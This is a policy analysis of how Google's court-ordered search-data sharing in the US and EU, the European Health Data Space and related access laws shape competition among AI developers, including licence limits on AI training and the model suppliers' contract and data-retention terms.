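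A more valuable misuse would be to choose pretraining text. Patel and Han's small models improved greatly with better web text, and Google's data records which pages billions of searches led to and where people stopped looking. A developer may use this data to decide which pages to add to its search index. If it then trained a general-purpose model on the highest-rated pages in that index, the text would come from the public web, and Google's data would only have guided its selection. This would go beyond improving search, but the finished model would contain little trace of it.

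Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment where nobody can combine it with other data. They must log every access, keep the logs for a year, delete the data after 13 months and document each model they train on it. An independent auditor checks the safeguards before the data arrives, again within six months, and then every year. The Commission can order extra audits if it suspects a breach.

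These rules should catch an engineer who copies a billion queries into a training set, because the transfer would appear in the logs. They are less suited to catching someone who takes out a short list of good websites in their notes. The audit covers the data, anything derived from it in the separate environment, and the teams that handle it. It does not cover departments without access, which at a large developer may include the team that trains the main model. To check for leaks, an auditor would have to compare the text that team chose with the rankings inside the environment.

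Google might be able to detect whether a recipient has trained a chatbot on the shared data by adapting a technique it used in 2011. Its engineers suspected Bing of learning from what people clicked on Google, so they attached unrelated pages to about 100 nonsense search terms and clicked on them using Microsoft's browser software. Within weeks Bing was showing the same pages for seven to nine of the terms. Google could plant invented searches in the shared data, then ask a recipient's chatbot about them with web search turned off. It would probably need the Commission's approval, because the order requires Google to remove searches that don't come from genuine users. The test would detect a model trained on the records themselves but not one trained on web pages chosen using the records.

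### The appeal and the first deadlines

Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it had appealed against the EU order to share search data. Oliver Bethell, its senior director for competition, said that sharing personal searches without adequate safeguards would cause "irreversible harm to user privacy" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). Google has also objected on privacy grounds to the American order on search data (Mulholland, 2026, *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*).

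An appeal doesn't suspend an EU decision, so Google also asked the General Court in Luxembourg for interim measures, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). These would put the order on hold until the court rules on the appeal. Google has to show that it has a serious case and that complying in the meantime would cause serious and irreparable harm. The court then weighs both sides' interests. Google's best argument is that leaked searches cannot be recalled. The Commission can respond that only audited companies will receive them. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

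Google must begin sharing search data in January 2027 unless the court intervenes, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google's application form and public information page were due by the end of August, and its template licences, test samples and cost estimates in September. By November, Google had to finish the anonymised dataset and tell the Commission how quickly it could deliver the data and which software it would use to detect personal details. Neither side appears to have announced whether Google met the November deadline.

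The final price is due in January. No company has publicly confirmed that it has applied. An applicant that starts now still has to sign a licence and pass the first audit, so rivals may not start training on Google's data until some months into 2027. The Commission must evaluate the measures by July 2028, when even the earliest recipients will have had the data for about eighteen months.

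## Google search data under the US antitrust judgment

The American order on Google's search data is a remedy for illegal conduct. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that accompany search results. The Justice Department and a large group of states had brought the case. For more than a decade, Google had paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default. About half of all US searches went through the defaults Google paid for, so rivals received too few searches to improve.

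The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop nearly all payments for default placement, which exceeded $26 billion in 2021. Judge Mehta refused both requests in the remedies opinion of 2 September 2025, *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025). A payment ban could have hurt small browser developers and raised phone prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. The judge also thought AI companies now had enough money to compete with Google for default placements. He instead banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share data and search results with rivals. The final judgment followed on 5 December 2025. Most of it took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years.

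### What Google must share

An antitrust remedy should deny a company the "fruits" of its violation. The judge decided that the main fruit was scale, meaning the searches that Google received and its rivals didn't, along with the user data from those searches. This principle explains most of what the judge cut from the plaintiffs' request. For example, they had asked for Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things, but the judge refused because it doesn't derive directly from user data.

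Google must give each approved rival a list of the pages in its web index. For each page, the list includes the address, any duplicates, when Google first saw and last crawled it, a spam score and a flag for device type. The list doesn't include the text of the pages, so the rival has to crawl them itself.

Google must also share the user data behind two of its systems. Glue is a very large log of queries, results and what people did with them, such as clicking or hovering over a link. RankEmbed is an AI model that finds relevant pages even when a query lacks the right words, and Google trained it partly on 70 days of search logs. Rivals get the logs, but not the models or the scores that human raters gave to pages.

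Google must also syndicate its search results, which means answering a rival's queries in real time with results the rival can show its own users. It must syndicate its text ads so that the rival can earn money from searches.

| | Plaintiffs' request | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Web index | Periodic releases, including data from partners and the Knowledge Graph | One snapshot, crawled pages only |
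| User data | Glue, RankEmbed and the data that trains Google's generative AI models | Glue and RankEmbed, at least twice |
| Ads data | Data used to target, rank and price text ads | None |
| Syndication licence | 10 years | 5 years |
| Price of syndicated results | At most marginal cost | No worse than other customers' terms |
| Syndicated share of a rival's US queries | Declining over 10 years | At most 40% in the first year, then declining |

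The 40 per cent cap reflects testimony that a new engine can learn to answer about 80 per cent of queries fairly quickly. The remaining 20 per cent or so are rare and much harder. The judge set the cap at twice that share because the evidence didn't show how rare a query had to be before a new engine would struggle with it.

Google can charge rivals only its marginal cost for index and user data, but it can charge more for syndicated search results. Brave, a small company with its own search index, persuaded the judge that cheap syndication would attract "white label" engines that relabel Google's results. Brave also sells its own results to other companies and could not have made a profit selling them at Google's marginal cost.

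### Who counts as a qualified competitor

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) allows only a "qualified competitor" to receive this data. The company must offer, or be a potential entrant in, general search, search text ads or generative AI products in the United States. It must also meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for search or search text ads. It does not need a minimum number of users. The government plaintiffs decide who qualifies after consulting a committee of five technical experts.

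Generative AI hardly came up in the first trial. By the remedies hearing in 2025, the judge saw chatbots as a threat to Google Search and wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance to them. The judgment therefore bars Google from requiring phone makers to install its Gemini app as a condition of licensing its app store, and it allows chatbot developers to qualify for the data. They can qualify because the words "or with" cover a company that competes with search engines without building a conventional one.

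The judge limited which AI products count. One of a product's main functions must be answering requests for information on a wide variety of topics, drawing on a broad range of public information. ChatGPT easily qualifies, but a chatbot that answers only farming questions does not, no matter how much it would benefit from better search.

Competitors must requalify every year. The plaintiffs called this red tape, but Google argued that a company could obtain the data and then abandon its plans to compete. The US District Court for the District of Columbia sided with Google in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) and named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that would have no trouble requalifying.

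### Training on shared data and on syndicated results

Recipients may use the licensed index and user data only to serve users through a search engine, search text ads or a chatbot. The plaintiffs worried that this would bar a rival from using the data to improve its algorithms. The judge rejected that narrow reading and allowed recipients to improve their algorithms and products with the data, as long as they aim to offer a competitive product in the relevant markets.

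That clause does not forbid training a general-purpose model. An AI company could argue that it may train the model behind its chatbot on Google's data, since a better model serves the chatbot's users. The argument is weaker if the same model also writes software or runs other companies' products, because those uses have little to do with search. The government and the expert committee write the template licence with input from Google, and its terms could settle whether such training is allowed.

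The rules for syndicated results are stricter. In a footnote to the opinion, the judge agreed with Google that competitors should not use them to train large language models. The judgment does not explicitly ban this, but it lets Google keep its ordinary restrictions on scraping, indexing and crawling the results.

A chatbot may use syndicated results to ground its answers. Google wanted to be able to set conditions such as a "Powered by Google" label or a fixed order of results. The judge limited Google to the least restrictive terms it already gives any syndication customer, partly because OpenAI had testified that it didn't want to recreate Google's page of links. A developer that later trains on its chatbot's conversations will probably have to remove the syndicated results first.

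It is also unclear whether Google must answer searches that a chatbot generates. Google must answer only queries from human users in the United States and may refuse "synthetic" ones, but a chatbot often turns one question into several searches that no person typed. The remedies opinion describes synthetic queries as made-up ones that a rival runs to develop its engine, which suggests that searches run for a real user should qualify.

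### The appeal

Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked the judge to pause the data and syndication duties during the appeal. The judge refused, calling the request premature because the licence terms, privacy safeguards and recipients were still unsettled. Google can ask again once these are settled. The duties were in force when PPC Land (2026) reported on Google's opening brief in May.

The judgment is in force, but privacy safeguards must be in place before Google shares user data. The plaintiffs set the safeguards, and Google then has up to six months to implement them. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has told the court the government's proposed measures go beyond the remedies order. It is unclear whether any company has qualified to receive the data yet.

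Google's main argument on appeal is that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it was the best search engine, so the contracts were lawful competition. If the appeals court agrees, the sharing duties end along with the rest of the judgment.

Google also argues that AI companies should get nothing even if the monopoly ruling stands. Their products didn't exist when the challenged conduct took place, and nobody claims that Google monopolises them. The judge found the AI market highly competitive, and OpenAI put its own share at about 85 per cent in December 2024. Google relies on the Microsoft antitrust case, in which courts made Microsoft help only products similar to the software it had suppressed.

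Mehta cites the same case for the opposite conclusion. The Microsoft remedy covered new technologies that could work in a similar way to the suppressed software, and chatbots that search the web retrieve information much as search engines do. Chatbots also need a search index to ground their answers, and Mehta found that Google's contracts had discouraged investment in search. AI companies may therefore have entered a market with few independent indexes to rent, even though Google is right that its contracts did not exclude ChatGPT from phones in 2015.

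Even if the appeals court removed chatbots from the judgment, some might still qualify as search engines. The judgment defines a search engine as a service that answers a query or prompt with website links and other information, and that is meant to meet a wide range of needs. ChatGPT arguably does this whenever it searches the web.

Google's other objection, made by Mulholland, its vice president for regulatory affairs, is that the duties would discourage competitors from building their own products. This would be a strong objection to the plaintiffs' original request, and Brave made a similar point about cheap syndication. It is weaker against the final terms, because rivals must crawl the web themselves, pay market prices for syndicated results and rely on those results less each year. At the remedies hearing, Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, added that repeated disclosure would reduce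 Google's own incentive to innovate. The plaintiffs' economist, Dr. Chipty, replied that stronger rivals would force Google to innovate more.

The government has appealed as well. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that antitrust enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and reverse the decision on payments. The states argue that without a ban on these payments, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. If Google can keep buying the defaults, a rival may improve its results with Google's data and still struggle to reach users.

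DuckDuckGo's chief executive also called the remedies insufficient. In the trial court, the company had warned that Google could refuse to supply search engines that have strong privacy protections by calling them out of the ordinary. It also feared that Google would drag out licence negotiations until the judgment expired. The judge accepted both concerns, so Google can't insist on "ordinary commercial" terms, and a syndication licence runs for its full five years whenever it begins.

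The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A decision is unlikely before 2027, since the same court took about four months after the hearing to rule in the Microsoft case.

### The American and European orders

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
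| Legal basis | Remedy for a proven violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law | Standing duty on gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, with no finding of wrongdoing |
| Recipients | Search, search ad and chatbot companies with a plan to compete, including new entrants | Search engines and searching chatbots with at least 50,000 monthly EU users and a track record or large funding |
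| Use in AI training | Allowed to improve a search engine or chatbot, with no express ban on general-purpose models; no language model training on syndicated results | Allowed for search functions, but not for general-purpose models |
| Duration | Six years, with at least two releases of user data and five-year syndication licences | Daily data for up to five years per recipient |

Google's duties under the US judgment depend on the monopoly ruling and end if a court overturns that ruling. In Europe, Google would still owe rivals its search data under the Digital Markets Act even if a court struck down the Commission's detailed terms.

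The American order is more open to newcomers, since a start-up with a credible plan and good security can apply before it has any users. But the user data shared under the order will age between releases. A recipient with millions of users can keep its ranking models current with those users' clicks, while a new engine has to wait for the next release.

### What the likely recipients could do with it

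The judge expected shared data to help smaller search engines most, but the index list is more useful to companies that can crawl faster. Suppose, using invented figures, that the list has 100 billion pages. A start-up that fetches 2,000 pages a second would need about 19 months to collect them all, while a large developer that fetches 50,000 a second would need 23 days. The start-up could begin with pages that appear in the click data, but it would still be well behind.

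Large developers could also use Google's spam scores to choose better pretraining text. The European order does not permit this, but under the American licence a developer could defend it as a way to improve its chatbot. The gain may be modest, because the leading developers already have their own filters and crawlers.

Google's experience suggests that the click data would add little to a general-purpose model. Google considered pretraining its base Gemini models on click and query data and decided the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. The judge also found that Gemini had no distinct advantage over other chatbots in factual accuracy. OpenAI would therefore probably gain more from Google's data through better search than through a better underlying model.

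Syndication could let a chatbot or a new search engine answer rare queries with Google's results from its first day. The cap does not favour small firms, because it is a percentage. An engine with 10 million US queries a month could send Google 4 million of them in the first year, and a chatbot with a billion could send 400 million.

As the cap falls, every recipient needs its own index or another supplier. OpenAI has the money to build an index, but DuckDuckGo would have to find the money. A small company can build one, as Brave did when its search engine began to rely entirely on its own index within about two years.

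## Health records for research under the European Health Data Space

A company that wants European hospital records for research will need a permit from a public authority. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) created the European Health Data Space, which gives patients and doctors better access to records for treatment and opens the records to "secondary use", meaning use for purposes other than the one they were collected for. The rules on secondary use take effect on 26 March 2029 and will require hospitals, care homes, health registries, drug and device makers and the developers of wellness apps to supply data. Individuals and firms with fewer than ten employees are generally exempt.

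### Records that come with labels

The duty covers patient records, insurance claims, disease registries and readings from medical devices. From March 2031 it will also cover genomes and the results of finished clinical trials. The Data Act excludes data that a manufacturer infers from device readings, but this regulation counts inferred data such as diagnoses as health data. Recipients can therefore get labels along with the health data, while a maintenance start-up relying on the Data Act has to piece its labels together from repair invoices.

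Article 53 lists the permitted purposes. One is "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms, including in medical devices", and the same clause mentions AI systems and digital health applications. The clause falls under scientific research, so the work must serve public health or the quality and safety of care, and aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. Under the preamble, privately funded research can qualify. The article does not ban training a general-purpose model, but the developer would have to show that it needs patients' records for a health purpose, which is much easier for a model that reads X-rays than for one that also writes software.

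### One application, step by step

Suppose a Belgian start-up with 12 employees wants to train software to recognise skin cancer. It needs photographs and the matching pathology results from hospitals in Belgium, Denmark and Finland. It starts with a public EU catalogue that describes the data sets in each country.

The start-up then files a single application, which the system forwards to the health data access body in each country, the public authority that decides on permits. The application must name everyone who will see the data, explain the expected benefit, list the software and computing power the project needs, and explain why anonymous data would not be enough. If the authorities accept that last explanation, the start-up will work with pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names. Google, by contrast, must anonymise its search data before rivals receive it.

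The applicant also needs suitable expertise, so the start-up may have to bring in a dermatologist. Each authority decides for its own country but may recognise a permit issued by another authority.

| Step | Normal limit | Limit with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Authority decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hospitals deliver the data to the authority | 3 months | 6 months |
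| Authority makes the data available | 2 months | Longer if the authority says so |
| Total | 8 months | At least 14 months |

Authorities may process public institutions' applications before private companies'. Before issuing a permit, the authority must estimate the fee, and the start-up can withdraw if it is too high. The fee can cover the authority's costs and the hospitals' costs of preparing the data, but not the commercial value of the records. Countries may offer discounts to groups such as university researchers and firms with fewer than ten employees, so the start-up, with 12, might not qualify.

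The start-up's engineers never receive a copy of the photographs. They log in to a secure processing environment, a computer system that the authority controls, and train their software there. Only people named in the permit may use it, and the system records what they do. The engineers can bring in their own data sets if the application described them. A permit can last up to ten years and be extended once by up to ten more.

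When engineers want to take a file out of the secure processing environment, the authority checks it and may release only non-personal data. A company that extracts personal records can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Whether a trained model may leave

The export rule has no explicit provision for trained models. Whether a model may be exported depends on whether its parameters still hold information about identifiable patients. A formula with 30 coefficients, fitted to data from 20,000 patients, reveals almost nothing about any of them. A large neural network can memorise some of its training examples, and a language model trained on doctors' letters might reproduce one.

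The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting a person's data from it, either directly or through queries, is insignificant. The opinion concerns the GDPR in general, but an authority deciding whether to allow an export would probably start from the same standard.

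An authority could test the skin-cancer model by showing it photographs from its training set mixed with an equal number of new ones. Models are often more confident about examples they have trained on, so an attacker who sees only the model's confidence may be able to tell which photographs were in the training set. Being right 51 per cent of the time is barely better than guessing, but at 80 per cent, someone with a photograph of a neighbour's mole could probably tell that the neighbour had been a patient at one of the hospitals. The start-up could add random noise during training to limit each patient's influence on the model, but this usually makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cancers.

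A model that cannot leave the secure processing environment cannot become a commercial product, because the doctors who want to use it are not named in the permit and so cannot access it there. The Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set technical requirements for these environments, which could settle how authorities should test models.

Recipients must also publish their "results or output" within 18 months of finishing. If this includes the model itself, every rival could use it. The start-up would argue that a report on the model's accuracy is enough, and the regulation doesn't resolve the point.

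### Who may apply and who may refuse

Any person or organisation in the EU may apply, whatever its size, including gatekeepers. A company based outside the EU may apply only if the Commission has recognised that its home country gives European applicants comparable access, or if that country has joined the EU's cross-border system, which will be possible from 2035. Large American developers can probably avoid this condition by applying through their Irish subsidiaries, although authorities must consider risks to public security.

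Health records can be used without patients' consent, but patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason. Opting out applies only to permits issued afterwards, so records stay in projects already under way. Countries may let public health bodies, but not companies working for themselves, use the records of people who have opted out, for instance to study a new epidemic. If young or immigrant patients opt out more often than others, the start-up's model will have fewer examples of their skin and may work less well for them.

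Companies have weaker grounds for refusing to share data than under the Data Act, where the manufacturer itself first decides whether to refuse. A drug maker must supply its trial data even if it contains trade secrets. It can identify the sensitive parts, but the authority decides how to protect them, for example by hiding some fields in the secure processing environment. The authority must refuse access if a serious risk to the trade secrets remains.

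The regulation forbids using the records to make decisions that harm people, such as refusing them a job, a loan or insurance. It also bans using them for advertising or to develop harmful products, such as tobacco or anything designed to be addictive. Countries may add safeguards for data from genomes, biobanks and wellness apps, so someone applying for access could face different conditions in Belgium and Finland.

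### What happened in Finland

Finland passed a similar law in 2019 and set up a permit authority called Findata. Before that, researchers who needed records from several institutions had to apply to each one, and a decision could take years. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health promised in its FAQ, *Usein kysyttyä*, that a single authority would be faster.

Findata grants permits for records that come from several institutions, private healthcare providers or the national patient record system, and it collects and links the data, according to its presentation. Some early applicants waited up to 14 months for a decision, but the average wait had fallen to three or four months by the time TEHDAS, a European project that prepared for the health data space, visited Finland (TEHDAS, 2023). In 2024 the median was 82 days, according to Quantify (2025), a company that conducts studies with Finnish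 health data. That median probably includes changes to existing permits, which outnumbered new permits by 183 to 114, so new applicants may have waited longer. None of these figures includes the time it takes to deliver the data.

Whether the law reduced research is disputed. Brück, Sanmark and colleagues (2024), in *European health regulations reduce registry-based research*, counted new permits for studies of existing records at Finnish university hospitals. They projected the 2015–2019 trend forward and predicted 587 permits at four hospitals in 2023. The hospitals granted 234, and the researchers added 78 as their share of Findata's permits. The total of 312 was 47 per cent below the prediction.

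The true shortfall is probably smaller, because the calculation counts each Findata permit once, although the average permit covered between 2.2 and 2.6 hospitals. Elsewhere in the paper, Brück and colleagues multiply Findata's permits by the number of hospitals to make the counts comparable. Doing the same here would cut the shortfall to between 26 and 31 per cent. They acknowledge that researchers may also have applied for fewer but larger projects, but permits for other kinds of medical research did not fall similarly when the law took effect. In a 2021 survey of 430 doctors, conducted during Findata's worst delays, 64 per cent said that research had become more expensive and 42 per cent said they had not started a study because of the new rules.

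About 87 per cent of access fees went to the institutions that hold the records and 13 per cent to Findata, according to TEHDAS. Kela, the Finnish social insurance institution, charges €1,000 in 2026 for a new research permit, or €150 for a student's thesis, and charges separately for providing the data (Kela, 2025). Researchers also pay for the secure environment, which has been compulsory for individual records since May 2022. Only nine environments qualified when Brück and colleagues wrote, all in Finland.

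Findata does not appear to publish a full breakdown of academic and commercial applicants. One company, Quantify, received 5 of the 114 new permits in 2024, so companies that specialise in this work can get them. Finland is still an imperfect guide to commercial demand under the EU regulation, which allows access for product development. Suomi.fi, the Finnish government's service portal, lists research, statistics, official planning and teaching as grounds for access to pseudonymised records, but not product development.

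### A shared facility and a long wait

Supporters expect the new system to help European companies compete. The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies argues in *The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market* that Europe could become a global leader in health data and the innovation that depends on it, including AI. Small developers may benefit in particular because one permit can cover the records of thousands of patients, so they avoid the sales calls that limited the compressor company. They also don't need to own a data centre, and large companies can't use theirs for data that must stay in the secure processing environment.

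In the invented quality formula from earlier, the entrant scored 4 and the large developer 15.8 once everyone had the data. Suppose the environment raises the entrant's usable resources from 1 to 3 and cuts the large developer's from 100 to 10. Their scores become 5.5 and 7.9. The large developer's score falls from about four times the entrant's to about 1.4 times, but the best product available to patients is half as good.

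A pilot project for the health data space found that limited computing power can be a serious problem. *User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data* (Forster, Garcia Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) describes how research teams in Denmark, Finland, France and Norway tried to predict heart disease and stroke from national records. The computing environments had too little power to train some of the machine learning models, and getting more was slow, so the analysts had to work with subsets of the data. Waiting for staff to check exports caused further delays, and Denmark charged extra for them.

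The teams could expect to wait about six months for a permit and another six for the data. Some got their data only after 18 months, which left less than six months for the analysis. French officials judged the planned environment unsuitable because it was foreign-owned, and the team had to settle for a random sample of 12 million people. All the teams had worked with their own country's records before, so a start-up applying for the first time would probably find the process harder.

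Delay can cost a small company far more than the fee. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Belgian start-up spends €100,000 a month, a quarter of its work depends on the photographs, and the fee is perhaps €40,000. Waiting eight months would cost it €200,000 in lost work, and waiting 18 months would cost €450,000. A large company can move its engineers to another project. The start-up can reduce the loss by writing and testing its software on made-up records in the right format, as the pilot teams did, but its investors may not wait for a result.

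The shared facility therefore helps small developers most when they need only a modest model and have enough money to last through the wait. Universities, and specialists that apply often, are better placed to benefit than a new firm with a single idea. The law's deadlines would shorten the pilot's typical 12-month wait to eight months if authorities and hospitals met them, but Finland's early backlog suggests that some will miss them at first.

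Large developers of general-purpose models probably gain little from the permit system, because they couldn't use most of their computing power and a very large model would be hard to clear for export. They can get health records more easily from patients themselves. From March 2029, people in the EU will be able to download parts of their own records, such as a patient summary, immediately and free of charge. Scans, test results and hospital discharge reports follow in 2031. Patients can upload these records to a chatbot, which can then base its answers on them, and neither the patient nor the developer needs a permit.

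The Commission is still preparing the system and has asked for comments on draft technical requirements for the cross-border network, according to *EU-Kommission*, a notice on the German research data site forschungsdaten.info. Countries must name their access bodies by March 2027. Once these bodies start issuing permits, they must publish each application and decision, including the reasons for refusals. Every two years they must also report the types of applicants, how long access took and how many AI applications resulted. The first report should appear in about 2031.

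## Which firms the laws favour

Figures on who receives data under the European Health Data Space won't be available until about 2031, and most of the other regimes have few recipients. But the regimes' rules already determine who can ask for data and what they can do with it. The farm machinery row in the table covers the American order against Deere, because European farmers rely on the Data Act.

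| Regime | Who must share | Who triggers the duty | Data covered | Who may receive it | Price | Permitted uses | Training general-purpose AI | Uptake so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Makers of connected products, except most small firms | The product's user | Readings, but not inferences | Almost any EU business except gatekeepers | Free for users; at cost for small recipients, more for large ones | Whatever the user agrees to, except a competing product | Yes, if the user agrees | No public figures |
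| UK and EU open banking | Payment account providers | The customer | Balances and transactions | Authorised or registered firms | Generally free | The service the customer requested | Only if the customer agrees | 18.8 million connections in the UK |
| US open banking (rule blocked) | Banks with at least $850 million in assets | The customer | 24 months of transactions, account terms | Companies the customer authorises | Free under the rule; now negotiated | What the requested service needs | Probably not under the rule; now depends on contracts | 100 million people, without an enforceable rule |
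| Farm machinery (Deere order) | Deere | The owner or repairer | Fault codes, manuals, machine readings | Owners and independent repairers | "Fair and reasonable" | Repair | Hardly relevant, since field records are excluded | About 1,000 daily users of the main tool |
| Google search data, EU | Google | A rival that applies | Anonymised records of searches | Search engines and searching chatbots with 50,000 EU users | Google's added costs plus a capped return | Improving search | No | One small buyer on the old terms; new terms due in January 2027 |
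| Google search data, US | Google | A rival that applies | List of web pages, user data, search results | Approved search, search ad and chatbot companies | Marginal cost for data; market terms for results | Competing in search or chatbots | No express ban for user data | No confirmed recipient |
| European Health Data Space | Hospitals, registries, drug and device makers | An applicant with a permit | Health records, including diagnoses | Any person or organisation in the EU | Fees that cover costs | Health research and products | Not banned, but hard to justify | Starts in March 2029 |

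OpenAI could obtain data under every regime except the Deere order. Microsoft could use all of those except the Data Act, the only one that excludes gatekeepers. The price of the data will rarely decide who benefits, because most of the regimes tie it to cost. When customers start the transfer, they mostly decide whether the recipient may train AI on their data. When a company applies for many people's records at once, a public authority or a court sets the limits.

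Of the data access schemes, only open banking has many users so far. Labelled health records and Google's search logs would probably interest AI developers more, but they have reached few recipients or none. The evidence on who gains therefore comes mainly from banking, from what businesses pay for AI and from the contracts under which they rent it.

### Newcomers in a single field

Open banking has narrowed the gap between banks and newcomers in budgeting apps and, less evenly, in lending. Another part of the Digital Markets Act, which lets people send their data from a gatekeeper to a company of their choice, provides similar evidence. According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), more than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, have used this right to launch services. That isn't many for a right that covers Google searches, Amazon purchases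 and Instagram posts. The Commission also enforces the law it was assessing.

The review also found that small firms often don't know what the law offers them. Ireland's consultation on the Data Act drew five submissions, none from a small or medium-sized firm, according to the Department of Enterprise's *SME Test* (2025). Yet the department cites a 2019 survey in which 40 per cent of such firms said they struggled to get the data they needed for new products.

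Data access can also work against a small firm. In *The EU Data Act*, Goikoetxea Gomez de Segura of the trade association ACT warns that a start-up could have to give a rival the usage data that makes it competitive. ACT would prefer voluntary sharing with incentives. The warning is overstated for the smallest start-ups, which are mostly exempt, but a machine builder with 120 employees must send its customers' readings to a multinational if those customers ask. Access narrows the gap between two firms only when the data holder is the stronger one, and the Data Act doesn't require this. Voluntary sharing would protect the machine builder, but it would do little for a start-up that needs data from a manufacturer with no reason to share.

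### What the data adds to a general-purpose model

The laws give large developers little that would directly improve their general-purpose models. The EU order on Google's data bans training such models on it, and bank customers have little reason to consent to their data being used that way. Even without a ban, the data may not help much. Google had all its own click data and decided against pretraining Gemini on it.

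The Data Act leaves the most room for AI training, since factories could agree to let developers train on their readings in return for payment, but no developer is known to have bought readings this way. Large developers stand to gain more from Google's search data, which would help their chatbots find better web pages to base answers on.

### Renting the model

Large developers can also earn money from data they never request, because a small recipient that wants to turn records into advice will often rent a language model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI are likely suppliers. Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment, and its index covers the spending of more than 70,000 US businesses. In August 2026, 43.8 per cent of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.8 per cent paid OpenAI. Only 3.6 per cent used platforms that offer open-weight models, whose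 developers publish the parameters so that others can run them. This figure overstates the use of open models, because the platforms also sell access to closed ones. Ramp's July edition, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, reports that businesses buying AI for the first time still choose the American model companies.

These figures don't separate out small firms or recipients of shared data, and they count a law firm with a few chatbot subscriptions the same as a start-up that builds its whole product on a rented model. Still, based on these figures, most American start-ups with a customer's records to analyse will probably go to one of two suppliers.

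The start-up will depend on the supplier much more than the reverse. In July the median business spent $11.95 per employee on AI, while the top 1 per cent spent a median of about $8,000 per employee. According to Ramp, that top group provides the vast majority of the model companies' revenue from businesses.

For many products, though, the rent is low. Ramp's average price for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 after the summer. Suppose a budgeting app has 50,000 users who each ask 20 questions a month, and each question uses 5,000 tokens, mostly bank records. The app uses 5 billion tokens a month, which cost $3,400 at the average price, or 82 cents per user per year. With Anthropic's Fable 5, which cost roughly $10 per million tokens in July, it would pay $12 per user per year, more than half the $20 in revenue assumed earlier for a small budgeting app. A recipient whose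 product needs the strongest model is much more exposed to its supplier than one that can use a cheap model and switch when prices change.

### What suppliers may do with customers' data

Rented models are less of a problem than they could be because standard business contracts mostly stop suppliers from training on customers' data. A start-up that sends tractor readings to a model under such a contract is therefore usually not helping to train its supplier's next one. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training models on customers' content, and OpenAI says it does not train on business data by default. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contain a similar commitment for paid use.

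The supplier may still keep the data. For its strongest models, Anthropic keeps data for at least 30 days by default, according to its *Covered Models*, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, and reviewers it approves can read that content, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. That article distinguishes between promising not to train on data and promising not to keep it. Attackers can steal stored data, and courts can demand it. In the New York Times's copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would normally have deleted.

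OpenAI offers approved businesses a contract under which it stores neither their prompts nor the model's replies. Anthropic has offered eligible customers a temporary version of this arrangement while it prepares a system for keeping the data on servers the customer controls. A large bank can probably negotiate such terms, but a start-up with ten employees may not qualify.

Some access laws conflict with AI suppliers' data retention. Recipients of Google's European search data must keep it in a separate computing environment. A small search engine might want a language model to judge which pages answer which queries, but it could hardly send the queries to a supplier that stores them for 30 days. OpenAI could run its own model inside its environment, while the small engine would probably have to use an open-weight model. Fortune (2026) notes that such models give businesses more control over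 their data, including more assurance that nobody will train a competing product on it. They may be the best route to independence for small recipients with strict security duties, although these firms still have to pay for the computers that run them.

The contracts also limit what a recipient can build. Anthropic's customers may not use its services to build a competing product or train a competing model without approval, and OpenAI's services agreement bars most use of its models' output to develop competing models. A model that predicts bearing failures probably doesn't compete with either company. But a budgeting app that already ran on Claude may now compete with Anthropic, which launched its own personal finance feature in November 2026. Anthropic might never object, since it sells its models for use in other companies' products, but it can end the contract for any reason with 30 days'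 notice.

### Where the data arrives

Large developers also have an advantage in attracting the data itself. Customers usually hold the access right, and will find it easiest to use in a product they already have open. ChatGPT and Claude ask users to connect their bank accounts, and European patients will be able to upload their health records.

*Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* (Bendinelli, 2025) explains how this advantage can grow. An assistant's memory stores a profile of the user's interests and projects, and its connectors reach outside sources such as an email inbox. Both make the assistant more useful as more data accumulates, so a new rival starts behind even if its model is just as good.

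The advantage comes more from memory than from connectors. Most assistants use the same open standard for connectors, the Model Context Protocol, so a small company's tool can connect to an inbox the same way Claude does. Memory was harder to move when Bendinelli wrote in December 2025. Most chatbots let users export their conversations, but none let them import conversations from a competitor.

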